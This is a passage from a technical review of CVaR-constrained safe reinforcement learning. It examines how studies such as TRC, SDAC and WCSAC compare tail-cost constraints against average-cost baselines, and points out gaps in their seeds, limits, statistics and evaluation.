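At α = 0.05, this margin is 640 for 1,000 episodes, and shrinking it to 25 would take about 655,000 episodes. Modeling the tail requires fewer. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (2021) does this with extreme value theory and provides confidence intervals. In its tests, the method clearly outperforms the simple tail average on heavy-tailed distributions. However, the model has to fit the data, and the fixed episode length cuts off the far tail of these costs.

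Testing all agents on the same random layouts, as Tetteh and Fleming do, can reduce the noise in a comparison, since no agent gets an easier set. The set still has to be large enough to include the difficult layouts.

### Seeds, selection and tuning

More evaluation episodes measure one trained agent more precisely, but they don't show how the next training run would turn out. On the harder Goal task, PPO-Lagrangian's CVaR averaged 297 over Tetteh and Fleming's three runs, with a standard deviation of 47. A conventional 95% interval for that average extends from about 150 to 440. With an interval that wide, a difference of 50 or even 100 between methods is little evidence that one is better.

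The way runs are combined also matters. Suppose three agents always incur costs of 10, 10 and 100. The average of their CVaRs is 40, but pooling their episodes gives a CVaR of 100 at α = 0.1, because the worst 10% of episodes all come from the third agent. The average describes a typical trained agent, while the pooled figure includes the risk of deploying a bad one. Tetteh and Fleming report the average, but call a method safe only if every run meets the limit.

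Sweeping several limits introduces selection bias. Suppose six settings all produce agents with a true CVaR of 40, and each gets 100 evaluation episodes. The lowest of the six estimates will average about 32 at α = 0.05, so the chosen limit will look better than it is. A researcher can avoid this by choosing the limit on one set of runs and episodes and reporting results from new ones. The same applies to choosing d or α for the CVaR method. Comparing many methods on many tasks creates a similar problem. With thirty comparisons at the 5% level, chance would produce one or two apparent differences. Hou and colleagues state that their intervals do not correct for this.

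Both methods should also get the same number of tuning runs. If a baseline is run at six limits with five seeds each, the CVaR method should get thirty runs too. Ray and colleagues tuned their algorithms by hand and warned that the results did not show the best each could do. Ji and colleagues found that Lagrangian methods are sensitive to their settings, which makes an untuned baseline easy to beat. Tetteh and Fleming's method uses a fixed penalty weight that differs between tasks, and they acknowledge that their tests of the method's components do not isolate the effect of this choice.

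### What the benchmarks report

The standard benchmarks supply most of the baseline numbers in this field. They include the three already introduced and OmniSafe, a software library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms. OmniSafe's results appear in its *On-Policy Algorithms*.

| Benchmark | Cost limit | Main statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | 25 | Mean reward, mean cost per episode, average cost per step over all of training |
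| Safety-Gymnasium | 25 | Mean reward and mean cost |
| OmniSafe | 25 | Mean and standard deviation of reward and cost |
| GUARD | 0 | Reward, cost per episode, average cost per step over training |

None of these is a tail statistic, and each benchmark uses a single limit, so its results can't trace a frontier across limits. Safety Gym's omission of tail statistics follows from its stated assumption that equal sums of cost usually carry equal risk, which Ray and colleagues use to defend average cost per step. If that assumption is true, it does not matter whether cost is concentrated in a few episodes, and there is no reason to constrain CVaR.

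OmniSafe's standard deviations are not a reliable guide to an agent's tail costs, because they are calculated from ten evaluations across several training seeds. PPO-Lagrangian's cost on the easier Goal task is 25.8 ± 35.0. If all the variation were between episodes, the Gaussian formula would give a CVaR of about 87 at α = 0.1. If it were all between seeds, the standard deviation would not measure any single agent's tail. A separate OmniSafe case study plots the distribution of episode costs during training, but leaves out points more than three standard deviations away. If episode costs were exponentially distributed, this would remove the 1.8% of episodes with the highest costs, which is more than a third of the worst 5%.

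Adding CVaR to GUARD's results would not make it a test of the two constraints, which coincide at its target cost of zero.

Papers on CVaR methods do not reliably report comparable CVaR figures. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* adjusts its penalty using measured CVaR, but Tetteh and Fleming point out that its main benchmark results give only mean cost. They also cite ORAC, a CVaR method whose published results include CVaR at α = 0.25 and 0.5, on modified tasks with 400-step episodes and a cost limit of 10. Those figures cannot be compared directly with CVaR at α = 0.1 from 1,000-step episodes with a limit of 25.

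## What happened when a trust-region CVaR method met lowered average limits?

One older study of a CVaR method did give its average-cost baselines lower limits. In *TRC*, published in a robotics journal in 2022, Dohyeong Kim and Songhwai Oh limited CVaR to 0.025 and ran the baselines at average limits of 0.025, 0.01 and 0.005. Their method, also called TRC, differs little from CPO except in its constraint. TRC scored higher than CPO with fewer violations on every robot, but even the lowest average limit was probably too loose to show whether CPO could have done as well.

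### Two averages in place of a tail

CPO can predict how an update will change the mean cost because expected costs add up step by step. CVaR does not add up in this way. Kim and Oh get around the problem with the Gaussian estimate of CVaR. If μ is the mean of the discounted cost return and S is the mean of its square, then

CVaR ≈ μ + k√(S − μ²)

The square root is the standard deviation, and k depends only on the tail fraction. The study uses α = 0.125, the worst eighth of episodes, so k is about 1.65.

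TRC has one critic that predicts future cost, as CPO does, and a second that predicts the square of future cost. The second critic learns from a step-by-step rule. If a step costs c and the discounted cost after it is Z′, the square of the total is

(c + γZ′)² = c² + 2γcZ′ + γ²Z′²

The last term is the squared cost from the next state, discounted by γ². The middle term multiplies present cost by later cost, so a costly step raises the prediction most when more cost is likely to follow. Violations concentrated in one episode therefore raise the prediction more than the same number spread over several episodes.

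The update also needs the CVaR of policies that the robot has not yet tried. Kim and Oh prove that, for Gaussian cost returns, the CVaR of a new policy is at most

μ̂ + k√(Ŝ − μ̂²) + error factor × D

Here μ̂ and Ŝ are predictions for the new policy from the old policy's episodes, and D is the largest gap between the two policies' action probabilities at any state. The last term is zero when the policies are identical. Kim and Oh drop this term because keeping it would allow only very small steps, and they limit the average KL divergence instead. The bound therefore motivates the update but does not guarantee that each new policy meets the limit.

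TRC then proceeds like CPO, with the estimated CVaR in place of the mean cost. In his slides, Oh explains that they chose a trust region over a learned multiplier because the multiplier tends to oscillate, which makes training unstable.

The Gaussian formula also determines how much each episode matters. An extra unit of cost in an episode with cost return Z counts in proportion to

1 + k(Z − μ)/σ

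where σ is the standard deviation. For the erratic agent, with its mean of 20, the weight is 6.8 for the episode that cost 140, 4.8 for the one that cost 100 and 0.4 for one that cost 8. Under an average limit, every episode has a weight of 1. Under an exact CVaR limit at this α, the weight is 8 inside the tail and 0 outside it. TRC's updates thus lean towards the costliest episodes, though less sharply than an exact CVaR constraint would, and a tail-specific effect is possible.

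### One CVaR limit against three average limits

Kim and Oh used Safety Gym's Goal task, with eight hazards and one goal placed at random, and tested the Point, Car and four-legged Doggo robots. Doggo was too hard to train directly, so they first taught it to walk to a given spot on open ground. The safe agent then only had to choose the spots. They trained each method with five random seeds per task.

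The cost used in training varied smoothly with the distance to the nearest hazard. It was 0.5 at the hazard's edge and approached 1 inside the hazard and 0 far from it. The reported violation rate is instead the number of actual violations divided by the length of the episode, so a rate of 0.003 means three violations in 1,000 steps.

Kim and Oh ran CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian at each of the three average limits and reported the best value for each method. They said that methods with different types of constraint are hard to compare. They gave the other CVaR methods the same limit as TRC. These were CPPO, PG-CVaR (the sampled method of Chow and colleagues) and WCSAC, which combines a Gaussian CVaR estimate with a learned multiplier.

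| Method | Limit on | Point: score; mean rate (CVaR) | Car: score; mean rate (CVaR) | Doggo: score; mean rate (CVaR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRC | CVaR | 12.9; 0.003 (0.017) | 15.6; 0.002 (0.016) | 11.1; 0.004 (0.019) |
| CPO | Mean | 8.3; 0.020 (0.058) | 12.9; 0.011 (0.041) | 6.0; 0.021 (0.056) |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | Mean | 6.1; 0.022 (0.060) | 4.2; 0.023 (0.102) | – |
| WCSAC | CVaR | −0.2; 0.016 (0.167) | 5.6; 0.003 (0.067) | 10.5; 0.001 (0.009) |
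| CPPO | CVaR | −1.7; 0.019 (0.124) | −1.2; 0.006 (0.052) | – |
| PG-CVaR | CVaR | 0.0; 0.026 (0.158) | −0.4; 0.024 (0.135) | – |

The score is the episode's reward divided by one plus its number of violations. Kim and Oh introduced it because reward tends to fall as violations do, but it is a poor measure of tail safety. For example, an agent that earns 20 per episode and always has three violations scores 5. An agent that earns the same reward but has no violations in 85% of its episodes and 20 in the rest also averages three violations, yet its average score is about 17, even though its CVaR is 20 and the first agent's is 3. At a given reward and mean number of violations, the score is higher for agents that concentrate their violations in a few episodes, which a CVaR limit is supposed to prevent. The score also doesn't show how much reward each agent earned.

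A separate plot for the Point robot shows reward against violations and includes CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian at every limit. TRC comes closest to combining high reward with few violations, and its five runs are close together. This is the study's best evidence that TRC did more than move along CPO's trade-off between reward and cost, since a stricter limit alone would normally lower reward. However, the plot counts all violations during training, so a method that learns to avoid hazards early has an advantage even if its final policy is no safer. The plot also leaves out CVaR, so it can't show how much reward each method earns at a given CVaR.

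### The average limit that nobody ran

TRC's mean violation rates, 0.002 to 0.004, are all below the lowest average limit in the study. Meeting an average limit of αd = 0.125 × 0.025, or about 0.003, would guarantee a CVaR within 0.025, but Kim and Oh did not test that limit. TRC's mean was at or below it on Point and Car, so, rounding aside, its CVaR there had to be within 0.025 however unevenly the violations fell. Compliance depended on the shape of the distribution only on Doggo.

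Setting CPO's limit to 0.003 might not have produced a violation rate of 0.003, because the limit applies to the discounted, smoothed cost, which can be higher or lower than the violation rate. A robot that passes close to a hazard incurs some cost without committing a violation, and one that just crosses the edge commits a violation but incurs only about half the maximum cost.

It is also unclear whether CPO met its own limit, because the results table has one row per method and doesn't show which limit was used. If CPO's rate of 0.020 on Point came from the run at 0.025, CPO was slightly under its limit, and a lower one could have reduced violations considerably. If it came from the run at 0.005, CPO was at about four times its limit, and lowering the limit further might have changed little.

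In either case, the type of constraint probably doesn't explain a lead in reward. An exact optimiser would earn at least as much under an average limit of 0.025 as under a CVaR limit of 0.025. If TRC earned more than CPO at 0.025, CPO had missed a better policy that its constraint allowed. TRC may have trained better, perhaps because the stronger penalty on hazards steered it away from poor policies early on.

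In the three-route case, the CVaR agent earned more reward by accepting a higher mean cost. TRC's agents had a lower mean cost than CPO's on every robot, so this study does not show that trade-off.

### Did the tail fall further than the mean?

Relative to the mean, TRC's tail was heavier than CPO's. On Point, TRC's CVaR was 71% lower than CPO's but its mean was 85% lower, so its CVaR was 5.7 times its mean, against 2.9 times for CPO. The ratios were 8.0 for TRC and 3.7 for CPO on Car, and 4.8 and 2.7 on Doggo.

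That doesn't settle the matter, because the ratio tends to rise as violations become rare. If violations occur in separate encounters with hazards, a more cautious robot may have fewer encounters of the same severity. The mean and variance then fall by the same factor, and the standard deviation falls by less. On Point, the study's mean and CVaR for CPO imply a standard deviation of 0.023. Cutting the mean to 0.003 in this way would leave 15% of the encounters, reducing the standard deviation to 0.009 and the CVaR to 0.018, compared with 0.017 for TRC.

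| Robot | CVaR reported for TRC | CPO at TRC's mean, if every episode shrank in proportion | CPO at TRC's mean, with fewer encounters of the same severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 0.017 | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| Car | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.015 |
| Doggo | 0.019 | 0.011 | 0.019 |

The last column closely matches TRC on all three robots, although its entries could be off by a tenth or more because the means have only one significant digit. TRC's tail is about what one would expect from an agent that meets hazards less often but otherwise behaves like CPO. These results show no sign of a tail-specific effect.

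They can't rule one out either, since a real CPO agent under a stricter limit may not behave like this. When Wagner and colleagues ran CPO at a limit of zero on the harder Goal task, its worst tenth of episodes cost at least seven times the mean. TRC's 5.7 on Point would compare well with a baseline like that. The comparison needs a CPO run whose mean cost matches TRC's.

It also needs a different measure of CVaR. Kim and Oh calculated the reported CVaRs from the mean and variance of the violations, using the same Gaussian formula that TRC uses in training, instead of averaging the worst episodes. At α = 0.125, a true CVaR can't exceed eight times the mean. WCSAC's reported CVaR is more than ten times its mean on Point and 22 times on Car, so both figures must be wrong. On Car, its true CVaR was at most about 0.028, not the 0.067 in the table, and may well have met the limit of 0.025. For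 other distributions the formula gives too low a CVaR, as it did for the erratic agent. The formula also favors any method trained to lower the same combination of mean and variance, as TRC is.

### Ten runs on a real robot

TRC and CPO differed most on Jackal, a wheeled robot that had to reach a goal without touching obstacles or walls. Kim and Oh trained the agents in simulation and then ran them on the real robot without further training. A collision ended the episode and added a cost equal to the number of steps remaining, as if a violation had occurred at each of those steps.

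| Method | Reward | Mean violation rate (CVaR) | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRC | 12.5 | 0.004 (0.024) | 0 of 10 |
| CPO | 3.2 | 0.276 (0.704) | 4 of 10 |
| WCSAC | −0.6 | 0.000 (0.000) | 0 of 10 |

WCSAC never hit anything, but it made no progress towards the goal. Kim and Oh attribute this to large violations early in training, which quickly drive up WCSAC's multiplier, after which the policy becomes far too cautious. Jackal's collision penalty makes such violations especially large.

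A CVaR limit should be most useful when costs come in large lumps, so Jackal is in principle a better test than the Goal tasks. But CPO's mean cost rate was 0.276, eleven times the loosest average limit possible. If its four collisions account for nearly all of that, each raised its episode's cost rate by about 0.69. An agent that met an average limit of 0.025 could then collide in no more than about one episode in 28. CPO's crashes are therefore evidence that it failed to meet its average limit on the real robot, but they don't show that the limit would have been too weak if met. The failure may have arisen in training or in the move from simulation to hardware.

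The sample is also very small, at ten episodes per method. TRC had no collisions, so the 95% interval for its true collision rate runs from 0% to 31%. CPO had four, which gives an interval of 12% to 74%. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.09 for the difference. At α = 0.125, the CVaR tail contains only 1.25 of the ten episodes.

Jackal nevertheless strongly influences the study's headline result, that TRC improved performance 1.93 times over the second-best method. This is the average of four ratios: 1.55 for Point, 1.21 for Car, 1.06 for Doggo and 3.91 for Jackal. The Jackal ratio compares rewards instead of scores, and collisions reduce reward by ending the episode early. Without Jackal, the average improvement is 1.27.

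### Methods that sampled the tail did worse

CPPO and PG-CVaR had the same CVaR limit as TRC, and both did worse than CPO. Their scores were at or below zero on Point and Car, and their reported CVaRs were higher than CPO's. CPPO had a lower mean violation rate than CPO on Car, 0.006 against 0.011, but its score was −1.2 against 12.9. During training, the violation rates of CPPO and PG-CVaR fluctuated widely, and their scores did not rise.

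Kim and Oh attribute this to noisy CVaR estimates, since both methods estimate the tail from sampled episodes and feed the result to a learned multiplier. The experiment can't separate the effect of the noise from that of the multiplier, because no method combined sampled CVaR with a trust region. The multiplier probably played some part, since TRPO-Lagrangian, which estimates only the mean, also had unsteady violation rates. On Car, it scored 4.2 to CPO's 12.9 with the same kind of constraint. Methods with the same type of limit thus differed more from each other than TRC did from CPO.

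TRC's results depended heavily on how it estimated future rewards and costs. Kim and Oh varied how many steps of observed rewards and costs the algorithm used before relying on its critics' predictions. Using only observed outcomes gave a similar score to an intermediate setting but high violation rates, while relying on predictions after one step gave the lowest score. All three versions used the same constraint, so a difference in violations between TRC and CPO need not come from the constraint.

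At α = 1, the factor k is zero, so the variance term drops out and TRC's constraint becomes CPO's. Running TRC's own code at α = 1 with several limits would have isolated the variance term's effect more cleanly, but the study includes no such runs. Kim and Oh later developed a version of TRC that learns from stored experience.

### Lowered limits since 2022

Later comparisons have mostly returned to a shared limit. *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applied a threshold of 15 to PPO-Lagrangian's mean cost, to WCSAC's CVaR and to its own method, which limits the probability that an episode's cost exceeds the threshold. PPO-Lagrangian kept its mean near 15, exceeded 15 in about 35% of episodes and earned the highest reward. Without a PPO-Lagrangian run at an average limit of 10 or 5, readers cannot tell how much reward the tail constraints saved compared with a lowered average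 limit. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* includes CPO as a baseline, but uses it to limit the probability of a costly episode rather than the average cost.

Tetteh and Fleming tested lower average limits on two simulated running robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper, which incur a cost of 1 at every step above a speed limit. At average limits of 25, 10 and 5, they trained PPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian, which adds a learned multiplier to an algorithm that reuses stored experience. For each method, they reported the highest-reward agent that passed their tail-safety test, a CVaR of at most 25. Their own method, OQ-SAC, penalises predicted tail cost.

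| Method | HalfCheetah reward | Hopper reward |
|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian, lowered limit | 1,693 (limit 10) | 1,000 (limit 5) |
| PPO-Lagrangian, lowered limit | None qualified | 1,319 (limit 5) |
| OQ-SAC | 2,868 | 877 |

Lowering the average limit was enough to bring the tail within 25 in three of the four cases. On Hopper, both baselines then earned more reward than OQ-SAC. On HalfCheetah, only one baseline kept the tail within 25, and OQ-SAC earned 69% more reward than that baseline.

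The baseline figures come from a single seed, while OQ-SAC's are averages over three, and results vary widely between seeds. At the usual limit of 25, SAC-Lagrangian's reward on HalfCheetah averaged 3,255 over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 2,757. OQ-SAC's reward on Hopper had a standard deviation of 556, which is more than the amount by which it trailed either baseline. The tuning was also uneven, since Tetteh and Fleming plot seven values of OQ-SAC's penalty weight for HalfCheetah, whereas each baseline had three limits. OQ-SAC also explores differently from SAC-Lagrangian, so its lead on HalfCheetah might not come from the tail penalty.

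Tetteh and Fleming did not repeat their lowered-limit experiments on navigation tasks, where hazards lie in the robot's way and caution reduces reward more. It is therefore still unknown whether CPO with a limit near αd would have matched TRC in TRC's Goal experiments.

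## What changes when only the constraint is switched?

Most CVaR methods become average-cost methods when α is set to 1. Running the same code at α = 1 and at a smaller α therefore isolates the effect of the constraint better than comparing TRC with CPO does. Most papers with such runs use off-policy algorithms, which learn from stored experience collected by earlier policies, whereas PPO and CPO learn only from fresh episodes. The results are useful as controlled tests of the constraint, but they do not show how well PPO or CPO would perform.

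Nearly all of these tests leave d unchanged, so the CVaR version is still stricter, and a lower average cost at a smaller α is expected. How far the tail cost falls relative to the mean, and how much reward the agent loses, are more informative.

### Off-policy TRC with and without the tail

Kim and Oh (2022), in *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk*, extended TRC to learn from stored experience and ran it at α = 0.125 (OffTRC) and α = 1 (OffCPO). Both versions had a limit of 0.025 per step and five seeds per task. They were tested on the three Goal tasks from the TRC study and on two simulated runners: HalfCheetah, whose cost rises as its torso tilts towards 45 degrees and beyond, and Walker2d, whose cost rises as its body sinks towards the ground.

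| Task | Total violations during training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Lower with CVaR | Higher with the average limit |
| Point Goal, Car Goal | Lower with CVaR | Similar |
| Walker2d, Doggo Goal | Similar | Similar |

A total over all of training measures average cost, so the average fell on three of the five tasks. Kim and Oh don't compare the two versions' tail costs, so it's unclear whether the worst episodes improved more than the rest. A lower d could explain all three reductions.

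The totals also depend heavily on what happens early in training. On HalfCheetah, an unconstrained version eventually stopped committing violations, so OffTRC's lower total there is weak evidence about the final agent. On Point Goal, Kim and Oh kept the constraint fixed and varied the amount of stored data in each OffTRC update. Doubling it from 5,000 to 10,000 steps left the final violation rate at 0.0007 and the reward at about 14.6, but cut total violations from 45,238 to 27,951. A difference in totals between OffTRC and OffCPO could likewise reflect how fast they learned.

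In Kim and Oh's experiments, learning from stored data made more difference than the type of constraint. OffCPO limits only the average cost, yet on the Goal tasks it had higher scores and fewer total violations than on-policy TRC, WCSAC and CPPO, all of which limit CVaR. These results contradict Kim and Oh's conclusion, drawn from the many violations of ordinary CPO, that preventing failures requires a constraint on a risk measure.

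### Is changing α different from changing d?

Kim and Oh also trained TRC and off-policy TRC at several values of α on Point Goal and plotted reward against total violations. Both increased with α. Raising an average limit would normally have the same effect, but they did not vary d for comparison.

The Gaussian constraint limits the mean cost to d − kσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the cost return and k grows as α shrinks. The two sweeps can therefore give different results only if agents with the same mean cost differ in σ. A smaller α then favours the agents with less variable costs.

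Even then, a plot of reward against total violations could not show an advantage for CVaR. By definition, an exact optimiser with an average-cost limit earns the highest possible reward at each level of average cost, so a CVaR constraint can at best match it on such a plot. Any benefit would appear only if the horizontal axis showed tail cost.

The α value of 0.125 comes from Kim and Oh's advice for designers who want at most 25 violations in 1,000 steps with 95% probability. They recommend setting d to 0.025 and choosing α so that k equals 1.645, the Gaussian value for 95%. Under the Gaussian assumption, their CVaR limit is therefore also a limit on the 95th percentile.

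### SDAC at α = 0.25

A later trust-region method, the safe distributional actor-critic (SDAC), uses the same constraint but computes the mean and standard deviation from a quantile critic. Kim, Lee and Oh (2023), in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, tested it at α = 0.25 and α = 1 with five seeds each. They ran both the Point and Car robots on the Goal task and on a Button task, in which the robot must press the right button while avoiding hazards and moving obstacles.

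At α = 1, SDAC's average cost settled almost exactly at the limit on three tasks and above it on Car Button. At α = 0.25, SDAC met the constraint on all four tasks. This required an average cost about 1.27 standard deviations below the limit, so the average fell along with the tail.

Kim and colleagues emphasise the number of constraint violations, counting one whenever the summed cost exceeds the limit. SDAC at α = 0.25 had 1.78 times fewer than the second-best algorithm. This count is very sensitive to the mean cost. If costs are Gaussian, an agent whose mean equals the limit exceeds it in half of its episodes. Lowering the mean by 1.27 standard deviations, without changing the spread, reduces that to about 10%. A lower d could produce the same improvement.

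On Car Button, SDAC at α = 0.25 also earned more reward than the other methods. As with TRC, its constraint was stricter, so the higher reward must have come from more successful training.

The mean-and-deviation formula has another weakness. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it may reduce uncertainty rather than risk. For an agent that incurs a cost of 10 in every episode, the formula gives a value of 10. If the agent then learns to avoid all cost in half of its episodes, its mean drops to 5 but its standard deviation rises from 0 to 5, so the formula gives 5 + 1.27 × 5, or about 11.4. The agent has improved, but its measured risk has gone up. True CVaR at α = 0.25 stays at 10.

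In the same experiments, WCSAC's average cost barely changed between α = 0.25 and α = 1. Kim and colleagues attribute this to WCSAC averaging the CVaRs predicted from many separate situations instead of taking the CVaR of the whole cost distribution. If half of the layouts always cost 0 and half always cost 50, the CVaR at α = 0.5 is 50. But the cost from any one layout is certain, so the predicted CVaR is either 0 or 50, and these average 25, the same as the mean. Differences between layouts, which may be the main source of bad episodes, therefore don't affect the constraint.

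### WCSAC when nearly all cost is in the tail

*WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) found a much larger effect of α on a task with only one layout. The paper compares its method with SAC-Lagrangian, which has the same structure but limits the average cost. In the task, StaticEnv, a Point robot starts from a random position and must reach a fixed goal near one fixed hazard. Every method had a cost limit of 15, three training seeds and 100 test episodes per seed.

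| Method | Mean cost | CVaR at α = 0.5 | CVaR at α = 0.1 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 28.6 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

The SAC-Lagrangian agent met its limit on average cost, but its CVaR at α = 0.1 was 142, more than nine times that limit. Yang and colleagues take the lower rows as evidence of better risk control, but the mean and the CVaR both fell by 90% from SAC-Lagrangian to WCSAC at α = 0.1.

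For three of the four agents, the CVaR at α = 0.1 is about ten times the mean, so nearly all their cost came from the worst tenth of episodes. A CVaR limit of 15 is then equivalent to a mean cost limit of 1.5, and the strictest WCSAC agent had a mean cost of 1.4. Yang and colleagues did not run SAC-Lagrangian with a limit of 1.5, so its reward at that limit is unknown.

WCSAC at α = 0.9 is the exception. Its CVaR was 7.5 times its mean cost, and it earned more reward than SAC-Lagrangian at a lower cost. The two agents exceeded the cost limit of 15 in a similar share of episodes, but extreme costs were much rarer with WCSAC. The α = 0.9 setting hardly targets the tail, even though this looks like a tail-specific effect. True CVaR at that setting is at most 11% above the mean, so any agent with a mean cost of up to 13.5 satisfies the limit.

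The Gaussian formula may explain the difference. At α = 0.9 it adds about 0.2 standard deviations to the mean, which can be a substantial penalty when a few very large costs inflate the standard deviation. Chance could also explain it. SAC-Lagrangian's 300 test episodes had a total cost of about 4,290, and four episodes spent entirely inside the hazard would account for 4,000 of that. With three training runs, one agent that occasionally got stuck could explain most of the difference.

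### Gaussian and quantile critics

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) ran a larger test in the journal version of this work, *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*. They compared α = 1 with α = 0.5 for two forms of WCSAC, one with the original Gaussian critic and one with a quantile critic. They trained ten seeds on StaticEnv with a limit of 8, and on Point Goal and Car Button with a limit of 25, then ran 1,000 test episodes per method. Each cell shows the change from α = 1 to α = 0.5.

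| Task | Critic | Mean cost | CVaR at α = 0.5 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv | Gaussian | 8.0 → 6.2 | 13.4 → 7.3 | 0.75 → 0.66 |
| StaticEnv | Quantile | 7.8 → 5.1 | 9.6 → 7.2 | 0.46 → 0.40 |
| Point Goal | Gaussian | 40.4 → 37.2 | 61.2 → 38.3 | 23.1 → 19.5 |
| Point Goal | Quantile | 23.4 → 20.8 | 28.7 → 22.6 | 15.5 → 9.2 |
| Car Button | Gaussian | 65.0 → 58.5 | 80.9 → 63.0 | 11.5 → 7.1 |
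| Car Button | Quantile | 24.0 → 16.0 | 32.3 → 20.1 | 1.4 → 0.6 |

Mean cost and reward fell in all six comparisons. In five of them, CVaR fell by a larger percentage than mean cost, which is the best evidence in these experiments of a tail-specific effect. The clearest case is Point Goal with the Gaussian critic, where mean cost fell by 8% and CVaR by 37%. If every episode's cost had fallen by 8%, CVaR would have been about 56 instead of 38. Lowering d slightly would probably not have produced the same result.

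This case should be read with caution, however, because its costs are surprisingly uniform for a task that reshuffles its hazards every episode. A mean of 37.2 and a CVaR of 38.3 imply that the better half of episodes averaged 36.2, almost the same as the worse half. Even if each step had an independent 3.7% chance of being unsafe, the worse half would average about 42. Tetteh and Fleming found very uneven costs on a version of the same task.

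Neither agent met its limit. Yang and colleagues report that the Gaussian version's penalty weight quickly fell to a small value on this task, apparently because the critic wrongly estimated that the agent was safe. A penalty that small should have little influence on the final policy. Because the results pool ten seeds, the worst 500 episodes may also come mostly from a few badly trained agents. A lower pooled CVaR could then reflect more similar training runs rather than milder bad episodes for each agent.

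The quantile version did meet its limits on Point Goal, but it lost 40% of its reward. At α = 1, its CVaR was 1.23 times its mean. If that ratio stayed the same, an average-limit agent would match the CVaR agent's CVaR of 22.6 with a mean of 18.4, which corresponds to lowering the limit from 25 to about 20. A run at that limit would show whether the CVaR constraint preserved more reward than a tighter average limit. Without that run, the lower reward could be due to caution in general.

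Changing the critic had a larger effect than changing the constraint on the two harder tasks. With the average limit kept in place, replacing the Gaussian critic with the quantile one reduced CVaR from 61.2 to 28.7 on Point Goal and from 80.9 to 32.3 on Car Button. Yang and colleagues suggest that quantile regression helps exploration and avoids overfitting. If a study compared the two constraints using different critics, readers could easily mistake a gain of this size for an effect of the CVaR constraint.

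### A test of accuracy in two spy games

Yang and colleagues also built two small games to see when the Gaussian estimate fails. A spy chooses a risk level a between 0 and 1 for each of up to 100 missions. Higher risk brings more information (the reward) but leaves more traces (the cost). Each mission's cost is drawn uniformly from between 0.5a and 1.5a. In the first game, every spy completes all 100 missions, so total costs are close to Gaussian. In the second, spies who have gathered too little information after five missions must retire, which splits the total costs into a low group and a high group.

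Both critics met the CVaR limit at every α in the first game. In the second, the quantile critic again met every limit, while the Gaussian critic was safe only at α of about 0.7 or higher and exceeded the limit by more as α fell. At low α, the quantile critic settled well below its limit and gave up reward unnecessarily.

These games test whether an algorithm can meet a CVaR limit, but a CVaR limit has little opportunity to outperform a lower average limit in them. If a spy takes the same risk on every mission in the first game, the mean cost is 100a and the CVaR at α = 0.1 is about 105a, so a CVaR limit of 25 is equivalent to an average limit of about 23.8. In the second game, a higher a raises the cost of each mission and makes early retirement less likely, so the mean and CVaR again rise together. In either game, a suitably lowered average limit would lead to the same risk level as the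 CVaR limit.

### PPO at α = 0.5 and WCSAC at α = 0.9

In an appendix to *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (2023), Hoang, Mai and Varakantham tested this switch in PPO, comparing PPO-Lagrangian with a version that has a Gaussian CVaR constraint at α = 0.5 on two tasks. The CVaR version earned more reward and had lower costs on both. The paper reports these results only as training curves and gives no tail costs, so readers can't tell whether the worst episodes improved more than the average.

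A lower d could account for the lower costs. The higher reward, like SDAC's on Car Button, must come from more successful training. A lower limit on average cost might have helped training in the same way, but Hoang and colleagues did not test one.

The best method in that appendix used a kind of lowered limit. Hoang and colleagues designed an algorithm called SIM, which trains an agent to imitate its good episodes and avoid its bad ones. Normally, a good episode must earn enough reward and keep its cost within the limit. In the CVaR version, the episode's cost plus 0.8 times the standard deviation of cost across all collected episodes must be within the limit, so every episode faces the same lower cutoff. With the paper's usual limit of 18 and a standard deviation of 10, the cutoff would be 10. This version of SIM earned more reward than the CVaR version of PPO at the same average cost.

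In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion about how much weight to give the tail. They used WCSAC as a baseline for their own method and set α = 0.9, which they considered WCSAC's best setting for both reward and cost. They used this setting on StaticEnv, with a limit of 8, and on highway-driving and puddle-avoidance tasks. The two papers share three authors, but they tested different algorithms, so the results do not directly contradict each other.

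The results in *WCSAC* support this choice on reward, which was highest at α = 0.9, but cost kept falling as α decreased. Jiang and colleagues give no figures for other values of α, and their plots show average cost, so it is unclear what happened in the tail or whether the average fell too. Still, the finding suggests that WCSAC performed best when its constraint was close to an ordinary average limit.

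## Do CVaR-constrained versions of PPO beat average-cost baselines?

In a 2026 test by Hou and colleagues, CPPO, a CVaR-constrained version of PPO, had lower tail costs than PPO-Lagrangian and CPO on all five tasks but earned less reward than CPO on each. It is hard to attribute either result to the constraint because CPPO ran on different code from the average-cost baselines, and those baselines exceeded their own cost limits more often than they met them.

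### A limit on low rewards

*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ying, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) introduced CPPO for robots that must keep working when their mass changes or their sensors become noisy. CPPO originally constrained reward rather than cost, requiring the mean reward over the worst fraction α of episodes to be at least β.

After each batch, CPPO scores an episode with total reward D as

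D − (λ/α) · max(η − D, 0)

where η is a learned threshold and λ a learned penalty weight. With α = 0.1, λ = 0.5 and η = 100, an episode that earns 60 falls 40 short and loses 200 points, while one that earns 120 loses nothing. The policy takes an ordinary PPO step towards higher reward, plus a second step that makes every action in a low-reward episode less likely, in proportion to the shortfall. The threshold η rises if fewer than α of the episodes fall below it, and drops if more do. The weight λ rises while the estimated tail mean is below β.

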